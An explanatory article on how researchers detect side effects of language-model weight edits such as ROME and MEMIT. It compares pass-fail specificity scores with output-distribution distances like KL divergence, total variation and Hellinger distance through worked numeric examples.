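# Output-distribution measures and pass-fail tests for detecting side effects of model edits

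## Model edits, side effects and output distributions

A model edit is a deliberate change to some of a trained language model's parameters, meant to alter one behaviour or one fact. The parameters are numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to any text. People edit models because facts go out of date and retraining a large model to correct a few of them costs too much. But the same parameters affect responses to many prompts. An edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle may also change what it writes about other buildings in Seattle, or about subjects unrelated to either city. Any change in behaviour outside the edit's purpose is a side effect.

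Researchers look for side effects either by asking the edited model test questions and counting how many it passes, or by comparing its output probabilities with the original model's. Both methods depend on how a model turns a prompt into probabilities.

### From a prompt to the next token

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, then

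p(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).

The outcome is the next-token distribution, the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token after that text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and the softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so an edit that raised all four logits by the same amount would leave the distribution unchanged. This is a good reason to compare two models by their probabilities rather than their logits.

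The model then has to select a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, so in the toy case it always writes "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "all" in 44% of draws and "the" in 33%. The model adds the selected token to the text, computes a new distribution, and repeats the process until the response ends. Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as the usual method in practice, since greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

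The decoding method affects which side effects a user can notice. If an edit shifts some probability from "all" to "the" but "all" remains the most likely next token, greedy decoding still picks "all". Sampling will pick "all" less often and "the" more often.

Two models are hard to compare when they write freely, because once they choose different tokens they are continuing different texts. Teacher forcing avoids this by feeding the model a fixed text and reading its prediction at each position. To test the answer "Charles Darwin" to a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the tester reads the probability of "Charles" after the question, then the probability of "Darwin" after the question plus "Charles", even if the model would have begun its answer differently. (Real tokens may be shorter than these words, but the procedure is the same.) A single pass through the network gives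 both probabilities, and their product is the model's probability of giving exactly that answer. The method comes from training, where the model receives the correct preceding text regardless of what it predicted.

### Changing one fact

The best-studied way to edit a fact, called locate-then-edit, is to find where the model stores it and change the weights there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle".

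To locate such facts, they ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 true statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually made the model fail to give the correct answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the normal run to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returned. The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. The recovery there came mostly from the feed-forward modules, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time.

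Meng and colleagues therefore modelled a weight matrix W inside such a module as a memory that pairs keys with values. When the model reads "Space Needle", the matrix receives a key, the vector k, which encodes the subject. It outputs the value Wk, which later layers use to produce "Seattle". To edit the fact, ROME searches for a new value v\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer, then changes W so that the Space Needle's key k\* yields v\*. To preserve the landmark's other properties, the search penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a". This penalty is a KL divergence, an average log ratio between two models' probabilities, so the editing method already used a distance between output distributions in 2022.

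The change to the matrix has a closed form:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces and is estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. The new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*. It maps any other key k to its old value plus Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, a number that measures how much k overlaps with the edited key. If there is no overlap, the value stays the same. If there is some, the value shifts in the same direction as the Space Needle's, but less far. This explains how a side effect arises within the edited layer, and it suggests that subjects similar to the edited one are most at risk.

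### Many facts, and the price of moving the rest

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues tested MEMIT with up to 10,000 edits at once in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME as imposing the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT fits it by least squares, so the fit need not be exact.

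In each layer MEMIT looks for the weight change Δ that minimises

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ · average of ‖Δk‖² over stored keys k.

The first term covers the new facts. Each fact has a key kᵢ and a desired value mᵢ, and the term is small when the changed matrix maps each key close to its value. The second term covers everything else the layer is supposed to keep. For a stored key k, the edit changes the layer's output from Wk to (W + Δ)k, a shift of Δk, and the penalty is the average squared size of that shift. The number λ weights the second term, so a larger λ protects other knowledge more. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value, which amounts to weighing the new facts against 15,000 old ones.

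λ controls the trade-off between storing a new fact and preserving the old ones. Suppose one new fact has a key of squared length s, and the stored keys have the same mean square, c, in every direction. The minimising Δ then closes a fraction s/(s + λc) of the gap between the old value and the desired one. When λ is zero, the edit stores the new fact completely but does nothing to protect the others from change. If λ is very large, the matrix hardly changes and the edit fails.

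In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked that the setting works as intended. They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, at several values of λ. Raising λ from 150 to 1.5 million cut the average size of Δk in layer 7, one of the five edited layers, from 0.356 to 0.00017. But the penalty acts inside the network, and later layers may amplify or absorb a shift. Liu, Xu and colleagues accept that the penalty's strength does not by itself determine how much unrelated behaviour changes, so that change has to be measured from the model's output.

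The stored keys are also only a sample, because nobody can list everything a model knows. Editing methods commonly use 100,000 facts from Wikipedia to represent that knowledge, according to *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's own method in principle restricts Δ to directions that leave the outputs for the sampled keys unchanged. In practice it also allows directions that change those outputs very little, and it doesn't guarantee the same protection for knowledge outside the sample.

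Side effects also build up over successive edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, report that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whereas computing all the edits jointly still worked at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, report a later decline for AlphaEdit, which held steady up to 3,000 edits and degraded after around 5,000. They also found that large-scale editing lowered performance on general language tasks and damaged refusal behaviour on a safety test, even though the edits concerned facts unrelated to what the model should refuse.

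### What a good edit has to do

Researchers judge an editing method mainly on three properties. Efficacy is success on the edited prompt. If the edit says that Michael Jordan plays baseball, the model should prefer "baseball" to "basketball" when asked for Jordan's sport in the words used for the edit. Generalisation is success on other wordings of the same question, which tests whether the model has done more than tie a new word to one sentence. Specificity is how far the edit leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, so the model should still say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball. The names vary, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls these properties reliability, generalisation and locality.

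Specificity measures whether an edit leaves a model's answers about other subjects unchanged, even if those answers are false. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field, then prompted it about another physicist, Robert Millikan. The original model had wrongly given Millikan's field as astronomy. After an edit with MEND, a method in which a second network learns to produce the weight changes, the answer changed to medicine. After the ROME edit it was still astronomy, so ROME did better on specificity here, although both answers were false.

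None of these properties means much alone, because an edit that does nothing has perfect specificity. In the MEMIT paper's test of 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEND scored 83.0% on specificity, close to the unedited model's 83.5%. Its efficacy was 15.7%, against 15.2% for the unedited model, so it had changed very little. MEMIT reached 98.9% on efficacy and 73.7% on specificity. These pass-fail scores are the percentage of test prompts on which the model meets a yes-or-no criterion. A ten-point drop in such a score does not measure how much the model's behaviour changed on the prompts that still passed.

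### The same question beyond editing

Several other operations change a model's parameters and can also have side effects. Quantisation stores the parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory. Pruning removes some of them, and *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) found that pruning disturbed a model's outputs more than quantisation did. Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge or memorised text, often by editing weights much as ROME does.

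In these fields too, a model can change while its score stays the same. A compressed model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has the same accuracy as before, and *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found such disagreement on individual questions. Some researchers therefore check both the scores and the probabilities. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which edits weights to remove memorised passages, measures the KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions on random texts and also runs standard benchmarks. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) calls compression "task-lossless" if it preserves accuracy on tasks and "distribution-lossless" if the output probabilities stay close to the original ones.

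The two standards need different inputs. Let P be the original model's distribution on some prompt and Q the edited model's. A pass-fail test usually compares Q with an answer that the dataset has fixed in advance, and does not use P. A distance is a number computed from both P and Q. Suppose an edit changed the four probabilities in the toy example from 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 to 0.36, 0.35, 0.18 and 0.11. The word "all" is still the most likely, so a test that checks only the top word records a pass, although "all" has lost eight percentage points to the other three words. Anyone checking an edit for side effects has to choose between testing whether each answer still passes and measuring how far the probabilities have moved.

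## How pass-fail tests of side effects work and what they miss

A pass-fail test for side effects needs a question that the edit should not affect, an expected answer, and a rule for deciding whether the model gave that answer. Several rules are in use, and the same edited model can do well under one and badly under another.

### Three scores for one question

Liu, Xu and colleagues explain the common rules with an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The edit does not concern Mike, who also works at the Illinois Institute of Technology, so "Where does Mike work?" is a neighbourhood prompt, a question about a similar subject whose answer should stay the same. The reference answer, which the dataset gives as correct, is "Illinois Institute of Technology".

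Exact-answer accuracy is the strictest score. The model passes only if it answers the question with the reference answer, token for token. Under greedy decoding, the tester can check this with one teacher-forced forward pass. The tester feeds the model the question followed by the reference answer and checks whether each answer token is the most likely one at its position. If they all are, the model would have produced the same answer unaided.

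Token accuracy uses the same pass but scores each token separately. Suppose the answer is "Illinois Institute of Technology", with one token per word. The edited model ranks "Stanford" first for the opening token, but given the correct preceding tokens, it ranks "Institute", "of" and "Technology" first in turn. It fails the exact-answer test but has a token accuracy of three out of four, or 75%.

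The comparison score compares the probabilities the model assigns to two fixed answers after the question, here "Illinois Institute of Technology" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The tester computes each answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens under teacher forcing. The model passes if the old answer is more likely than the edit's target, even if both are very unlikely and the model would actually answer "Stanford". Some versions average the tokens' log probabilities instead. The two methods give the same result when the answers have the same number of tokens, but multiplying puts a longer answer at a disadvantage.

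Meng and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2022 along with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to write into a model, each with ten neighbourhood prompts. They considered the older question set ZsRE poor at detecting damage because its unrelated questions come from a huge range of facts, while an edit is most likely to affect facts about similar subjects. On ZsRE, GPT-2 XL's specificity was 24.2% before any edit and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits with seven editors, including 24.1% with MEND. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, MEND cut the score from 78.1% to 37.9%.

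### What the output is compared with, and how finely

All three scores compare the edited model's answers with answers in the dataset and are built from yes-or-no labels. Discussions of side effects often conflate these two separate choices. The first is the reference, which can be a recorded answer or the original model's own output. The second is the resolution, since the result for each question can be a label or a continuous quantity.

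A pass-fail test can compare the edited model's answers with the original model's instead of with recorded answers. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) ask both models the same question, one unrelated to the edit, and measure the share of answer tokens on which they agree. An unedited model scores 100% by construction, but each token still counts only as a match or a mismatch.

A measure can also take its answers from the dataset but give a continuous result. Besides counting how often the old answer is more probable than the new one, Meng and colleagues report the average difference, the old answer's probability minus the new one's. On neighbourhood prompts, this was 5.0 percentage points for unedited GPT-2 XL, 4.2 after editing with ROME and −11.6 after MEND.

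| | Reference: the dataset's answer | Reference: the original model |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | Exact-answer accuracy, token accuracy, comparison score | Share of answer tokens on which the two models agree |
| **Continuous** | Average gap between the old and new answers' probabilities | KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions |

Using a recorded answer and using coarse labels are different faults, and a tester can correct either one alone. Liu and colleagues define specificity as the similarity between a model's behaviour before and after the edit, and they correctly point out that the usual scores replace all of the original behaviour with one fixed answer. They also claim that this replacement allows only true-or-false judgements, but the probability gap in CounterFact is a counterexample.

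If an experiment changes both a test's reference and its resolution, we can't tell which change mattered. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) tested several editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On multiple-choice questions about unrelated knowledge, even the worst editor, ROME, scored only 1.17% below the unedited model. When the score measured how similar the edited model's text was to the original's, every editor fell short by at least 16.56%. The second test had a different reference and a finer resolution, and it also used different questions. According to the paper, each edit came with only a few multiple-choice questions, so chance could account for some of the small gap on that test.

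Both kinds of reference remain in use. *MuEdit* (2026) defines locality as the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model's top answer matches the recorded answer. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) instead requires the same response before and after the edit, with the capital of France as an example. If the original model answers "Paris", the two definitions require the same answer. They differ on questions that the original model gets wrong, so the number of such questions in a test set matters.

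### Scoring a model that nobody has edited

An unedited model has no side effects, so a sound test for side effects should give it a perfect score. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They drew 2,000 specificity questions from each of two datasets, ZsRE and a version of CounterFact, let the model answer freely, and used another language model, gpt-5-nano, to judge whether each response agreed with the reference answer. They then computed the usual scores for the unedited model, separately for the questions where its response agreed and those where it didn't.

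| Dataset | Model's own response | Share of questions | Exact-answer accuracy | Token accuracy | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | Agrees with reference | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% | – |
| ZsRE | Disagrees | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% | – |
| CounterFact | Agrees with reference | 51% | 35.7% | – | 97.6% |
| CounterFact | Disagrees | 49% | 0.0% | – | 81.2% |

ZsRE has no comparison score because it supplies no false answer to compare with the true one.

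An exact-answer test can miss side effects on questions that the model already answered wrongly before the edit. On two thirds of the ZsRE questions, the model's response did not match the reference answer that edits are supposed to preserve. Suppose the original model wrongly answers "IBM" to one of these questions. If an edit changes the response to "Stanford", the model fails both times and the test does not detect the side effect. If the edit happens to change it to the reference answer, the score goes up, although the behaviour has changed just as much. An edited model can therefore score higher than the original on a test of damage, as some did in Liu and colleagues' later experiments.

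The 33% figure is for one model on one dataset, as judged by a third model. A model that knows more would presumably match more of the dataset's answers. A tester can also remove the mismatch by dropping the questions that the original model gets wrong, but this discards most of ZsRE. Specificity also covers the model's wrong answers, which the test would then no longer check.

Exact-answer tests reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. "MIT" fails against "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and so does a full sentence that contains the expected name. On ZsRE, only 0.5% of the model's responses that agreed with the reference matched it exactly. The figure was much higher on CounterFact, at 35.7%, probably because many of its prompts are unfinished statements, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the next word is naturally the answer.

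The score is a poor way to detect side effects because it starts near zero. The unedited model gets 0.2% on the whole ZsRE set, so an edit that ruined every answer could lower the score by only 0.2 points.

More lenient matching helps but introduces other errors. Some newer datasets have the model write a fixed number of tokens and count a pass if any accepted form of the answer appears. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked 200 such cases by hand. In one, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament, then said De Gasperi was born in Rome, which counted as a match. They found that longer outputs produced more of these false passes, and that some editors benefited more than others.

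The scoring rule can change which editor looks best. Pohl and colleagues scored four editors on CounterFact with GPT-J. Their scores covered both the edits and the answers that should stay the same. MEMIT came first under the comparison rule (0.866) and last under token accuracy (0.312). The unedited model scored 0.614 under the comparison rule, 0.095 under token accuracy and 0.200 under string matching.

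Scoring choices also have large effects outside model editing. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) scored the same responses from one model to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only the filter that extracts the final answer. Reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Token accuracy on ZsRE was 40.6% where the model's response agreed with the reference and 37.6% where it did not, so most of the score comes from something other than knowing the fact. Liu and colleagues attribute this to teacher forcing, which gives the model the earlier part of the reference answer as it predicts each token. Suppose the question is where Mike works and the reference answer is "Illinois Institute of Technology". A model that doesn't know could miss "Illinois" and "Institute" but still predict "of" and "Technology" from the words before them, scoring 50%. An edit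 that destroyed the model's knowledge of Mike's workplace might therefore leave its predictions of those two tokens unchanged.

Teacher forcing also inflates measures of whether an edit worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) scored the edited facts themselves, first with teacher forcing and then with the model continuing from its own output. Every editor scored lower without teacher forcing, and the weaker editors' scores fell most. When a model continues from its own output, one wrong token can lead to more errors later in the answer, whereas teacher forcing replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next.

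Fluency affects the comparison score differently, because that score compares the probabilities of two answers. Suppose that after "Where does Mike work?" the model gives "Illinois" a probability of 2% and "Massachusetts" 1%, and that "Institute of Technology" follows "Illinois" 30% of the time and "Massachusetts" 90% of the time. The correct answer, "Illinois Institute of Technology", then has a probability of 0.6% and the wrong one 0.9%. The model fails the test even though it gave the correct answer a higher probability at the first word, where the question had the most influence.

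On CounterFact, the unedited model preferred the true answer to the false one in 81.2% of the cases where its own response disagreed with the dataset. Liu and colleagues see this as another effect of fluency, which may be partly right, but partial knowledge would produce the same result. A model that wrongly places Mike at the University of Chicago may still have learned enough to rank Illinois above Massachusetts. The check cannot separate the two explanations, but repeating the comparison without Mike's name would help, because any preference that remained could not come from knowledge about Mike.

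The comparison score is easy to pass, and a model can still pass after its answer has changed. If an edit changes the model's answer about Mike from Illinois to Stanford, the model fails only if Massachusetts, the edit's new answer, has also become more likely than Illinois. Meng and colleagues designed the score to catch the new answer spreading to neighbouring subjects, and it suits that purpose. As a general measure of side effects, it misses every change that does not make the new answer more likely relative to the original one.

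### Losses that gains conceal

The faults so far concern how a test scores a single question. Adding up the scores introduces another, because new passes can offset new failures.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models with six quantisation schemes and tested them on seven benchmarks. Up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong, even though accuracy changed by only 0 to 2%. People usually took such a small change as evidence that a compressed model was as good as the original. Only one scheme, which kept the weights at 8 bits and the activations at 16, caused almost no switching.

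Dutta and colleagues call these switches flips. They count changes in whether an answer is correct, whereas *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* counts changes in the most likely token. Dutta and colleagues exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. In free text, two models' wrong answers rarely match token for token, so including these changes would inflate the count. In multiple-choice tests, they thought users might care less about such changes. Including them would have raised the number of flips by 19% on the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag and by 43% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. There is less reason to exclude them in a test for side effects, because a new wrong answer is still a change in behaviour.

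It is surprising at first that about as many answers switch from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Each MMLU question has three wrong options and only one right one, so a random switch is more likely to make a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. If the model also gets most questions right, random disturbance should make it lose far more correct answers than it gains.

Quantisation can change a larger share of a model's wrong answers than of its right ones because wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, meaning smaller gaps in probability between the model's top two options. Quantisation disturbs the probabilities slightly, and a slight disturbance is more likely to reverse a small gap. For Llama-2-70B-chat on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Under one 4-bit scheme, 5.0% of this model's right answers changed, compared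 with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

Suppose such a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At these rates, 30 right answers become wrong and about 53 wrong answers change. If a third of those 53 become right, the model gains 18 right answers. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that the share that become right is usually above a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. This brings gains and losses even closer.

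Newer evidence suggests that the pattern persists in later models. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons of a compressed model with its original on the same test items, covering models of 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of items whose correctness changed was 12.0%. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they differed on which items they got right. In the most extreme case, a subject test with 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly and got 34 right that the original had missed.

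That case is unusual, and exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a small test. The collection also contains only what people chose to publish, so it does not estimate how compression behaves in general. Still, better methods reduced the disturbance within it, and the newer releases changed individual answers only about a third as often as the 2023 ones. Accuracy understated the disturbance by almost the same factor in both groups, with the number of changed answers a little over five times the net change.

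Dutta and colleagues used their results to distinguish capability metrics from distance metrics, a distinction that applies equally to edits. A capability metric, such as accuracy, measures how good a model is at a task. A distance metric measures how far a model's behaviour is from a baseline model's, and they put both flips and KL divergence in this group. Someone who wants a compressed model to stand in for the original needs a distance metric. So does someone who wants an edit to leave unrelated behaviour alone, because specificity concerns any change, including an improvement.

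*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses McNemar's test to detect degradation. The test considers only the items whose correctness changed and checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would allow. This method can detect a drop in accuracy as small as 0.3%. In Singh's case of 34 losses and 34 gains, a McNemar test finds no evidence of a difference in accuracy. That result is correct about whether the model got worse, but it leaves open whether the model changed.

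Changes can cancel out in continuous measures as well as in pass-fail labels. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.2 each, its perplexity on them is 5. If compression changes these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.1, the perplexity is still 5, because one has doubled and the other has halved. The changes cancel because the tester averages each model's scores on a fixed text before comparing the models.

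Counting flips avoids cancellation because it compares the two models on each question before adding up the results. Flips are themselves pass-fail labels, and a tester needs only the per-question results of an ordinary benchmark to count them. Dutta and colleagues' findings are therefore evidence against comparing totals, but not against using pass-fail labels. Keeping only the questions that the original model answered correctly gives part of the same benefit, since every changed label is then a loss and no gains can offset it.

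An item-by-item count still misses any shift in probability that leaves the label unchanged.

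## The distances used to compare two output distributions

Suppose someone edits a model so that it places the Louvre in Rome, then gives the original and the edited model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The edit does not concern the Eiffel Tower, so any change in the next-token distribution is a side effect. Take these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Original model, P | Edited model, Q |
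|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Vatican | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Lyon | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| All others together | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The numbers are made up, but real edits can cause similar changes. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-2-medium to place the Louvre in Rome and found that mentioning the museum raised the logits of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". CounterFact's comparison score would record a pass here, since Paris is still more probable than Rome. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed averaging a KL divergence over the neighbourhood prompts instead, because it covers the whole vocabulary.

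### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Forward KL takes the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token and averages these logs, weighting each by the original model's probability:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v)).

For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the five terms sum to 0.2140 − 0.0693 − 0.0403 + 0.0376 + 0.0211 = 0.163 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Since e^−0.163 is 0.85, the edited model gives tokens sampled from the original about 15% less probability than the original does, measured by the geometric mean.

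Reverse KL swaps the two models, so the weights come from the edited model:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(v) ln(Q(v) / P(v)).

Its terms are −0.1498, 0.1386, 0.3022, −0.0235 and −0.0190, which sum to 0.249 nats. As the example shows, KL is not symmetric. In both directions, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

The negative terms make it hard to see how much each token contributes. In forward KL, Rome and Vatican seem to reduce the distance, although both changed a lot. Adding Q(v) − P(v) to each term of forward KL makes every token's contribution zero or positive. The total stays the same because the additions sum to zero. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) lists this form as an equivalent definition. For reverse KL, the added term is P(v) − Q(v).

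After this adjustment, Vatican contributes 0.090 nats to forward KL and 0.172 to reverse KL. The log ratio has the same size in both directions, about 2.01, because the probability rose by a factor of 7.5, but its weight is 0.02 in forward KL and 0.15 in reverse KL. Vatican accounts for almost the whole gap between the two totals.

Forward and reverse KL differ most when one model gives a token a probability near zero. Forward KL becomes very large if the edited model hardly ever produces a token that the original often produced. Reverse KL becomes very large if the edited model often produces a token that the original hardly ever did. Forward KL stays moderate in that case because the token's adjusted contribution cannot exceed its new probability. A softmax gives every token some probability, so both directions are finite in exact arithmetic, but a single token can still dominate either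 one.

Most work on side effects, including that of Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, uses forward KL. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* justifies this choice on the grounds that the aim is to see how a change disturbs the original model's own decisions. Forward KL therefore suits a check for lost behaviour. Reverse KL is more sensitive when an edited model has begun to write things the original almost never wrote. Forward KL still registers such a change, and in the example, Vatican is still its largest contributor.

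### Distances with an upper limit

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids very large values by comparing each model with the average of the two. With M = (P + Q)/2,

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

The averaged distribution, M, in the example is (0.51, 0.15, 0.085, 0.065, 0.19). The original model is 0.055 nats from M and the edited model is 0.038 nats from it, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is their mean, is 0.047 nats. M includes half of each model's probability for a token, so neither model's probability can be more than twice the value in M, and no log ratio can exceed ln 2. The measure therefore ranges from 0 to ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the range *Beyond Entropy* (2026) gives. With base-2 logarithms, the limit is 1 and the example's value is 0.067. The measure is symmetric and is most sensitive to tokens that one model produces far more often than the other.

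Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|.

The differences are 0.18, 0.10, 0.13, 0.03 and 0.02, so the total variation, which is half their sum, is 0.23. Total variation ranges from 0 to 1 and is symmetric. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, interpret it as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, 23 percentage points moved from Paris, Lyon and the other tokens to Rome and Vatican.

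The total variation distance is also the largest change in the probability of any set of next tokens. On this prompt, the largest change is in how often the model names Rome or the Vatican, which rises 23 points, from 12% in the original model to 35% in the edited one. So whatever property of the next token matters to a user, its probability has changed by at most 23 points on this prompt.

Total variation gives the same weight to a change from 0.02 to 0.15 as to one from 0.47 to 0.60. Probabilities near zero cause no problems, but they get no extra weight. An output that the original model almost never produced counts only for the probability it gained, even if it is now a thousand times as likely.

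Hellinger distance takes the square roots of the probabilities before comparing them:

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√P(v) − √Q(v))² ).

The Hellinger distance in the example is 0.22. It again ranges from 0 to 1, and it is symmetric. Taking square roots enlarges differences between small probabilities more than differences between large ones, so a rise from 0 to 0.15 adds 0.075 to the sum under the outer root, whereas a rise from 0.60 to 0.75 adds only 0.004. Hellinger distance therefore gives extra weight to new outputs, but no single one can raise the total without limit. *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (2020) proves that total variation is never less than H² and never more than √2·H, so in the example it lies between 0.05 and 0.31.

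The table below varies the example to show how each measure behaves near zero. In the "rarer Vatican" column, the original model gives Vatican a probability of 0.0002 instead of 0.02, and the difference goes to the other tokens. In the "lost Lyon" column, the edit only moves probability from Lyon to Paris, cutting Lyon from 0.08 to one in a million. The last column is Vatican's share of the total in the original example, using the adjusted terms for KL and the squared value for Hellinger distance.

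| Measure | Example | Rarer Vatican | Lost Lyon | Vatican's share in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.163 | 0.225 | 0.828 | 55% |
| Reverse KL | 0.249 | 0.922 | 0.085 | 69% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.047 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 60% |
| Total variation | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 28% |
| Hellinger | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 62% |

The loss of Lyon is five times as large as the original side effect when measured by forward KL, but about a third as large when measured by total variation. Both results are correct. Forward KL is high because the edited model has almost stopped producing an answer that the original model gave 8% of the time, while total variation is low because the other 92% of the probability mass has not moved.

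Qamar and colleagues, who study quantised models, prefer total variation and Jensen-Shannon because KL has no upper limit and a mismatch in small probabilities can dominate it. This makes sense if the small probabilities are noise, as they may well be after heavy rounding of the weights. But an edit that makes a rare and harmful output more common also changes a small probability, so total variation and Jensen-Shannon could hide the change that a tester most wants to find.

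A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, because Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2). In the example, KL is 0.163 nats, so total variation is at most 0.29. But Sason and Verdú point out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL divergence is arbitrarily large.

### Comparing values across measures and edits

A Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.047 and a total variation of 0.23 can't be compared directly because they are on different scales. If the edited model had moved half as far, to the averaged distribution M, total variation would halve to 0.115, while forward KL would fall to about a third, from 0.163 to 0.055. For very small changes, KL and Jensen-Shannon grow with the square of the change, so halving the change divides them by four, while total variation and Hellinger distance grow in proportion to it. An average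 of KL over many prompts therefore depends more on the few prompts whose outputs changed most than an average of total variation does.

Papers also define these distances differently. Sason and Verdú leave the factor ½ out of both total variation and Jensen-Shannon, so their formulas would give 0.46 for total variation and 0.093 for Jensen-Shannon in the example. Anyone comparing values from two papers has to check the formulas and the base of the logarithm.

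The distances also depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. The example treats all other tokens as one outcome, which hides any shift in probability among them. Qamar and colleagues prove that merging outcomes this way can never increase total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence. If every token were listed separately, the example's total variation could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.41. It would be 0.41 if none of those other tokens had nonzero probability under both models.

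Some of these measures can also be used to bound the total change from several edits, because they are true distances. A true distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Total variation and Hellinger distance both qualify, according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), as does the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence, according to *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018). Neither KL nor its square root qualifies. If one edit moves a prompt's output distribution by a total variation of 0.1 and the next moves it by another 0.1, the result is at most 0.2 from the original.

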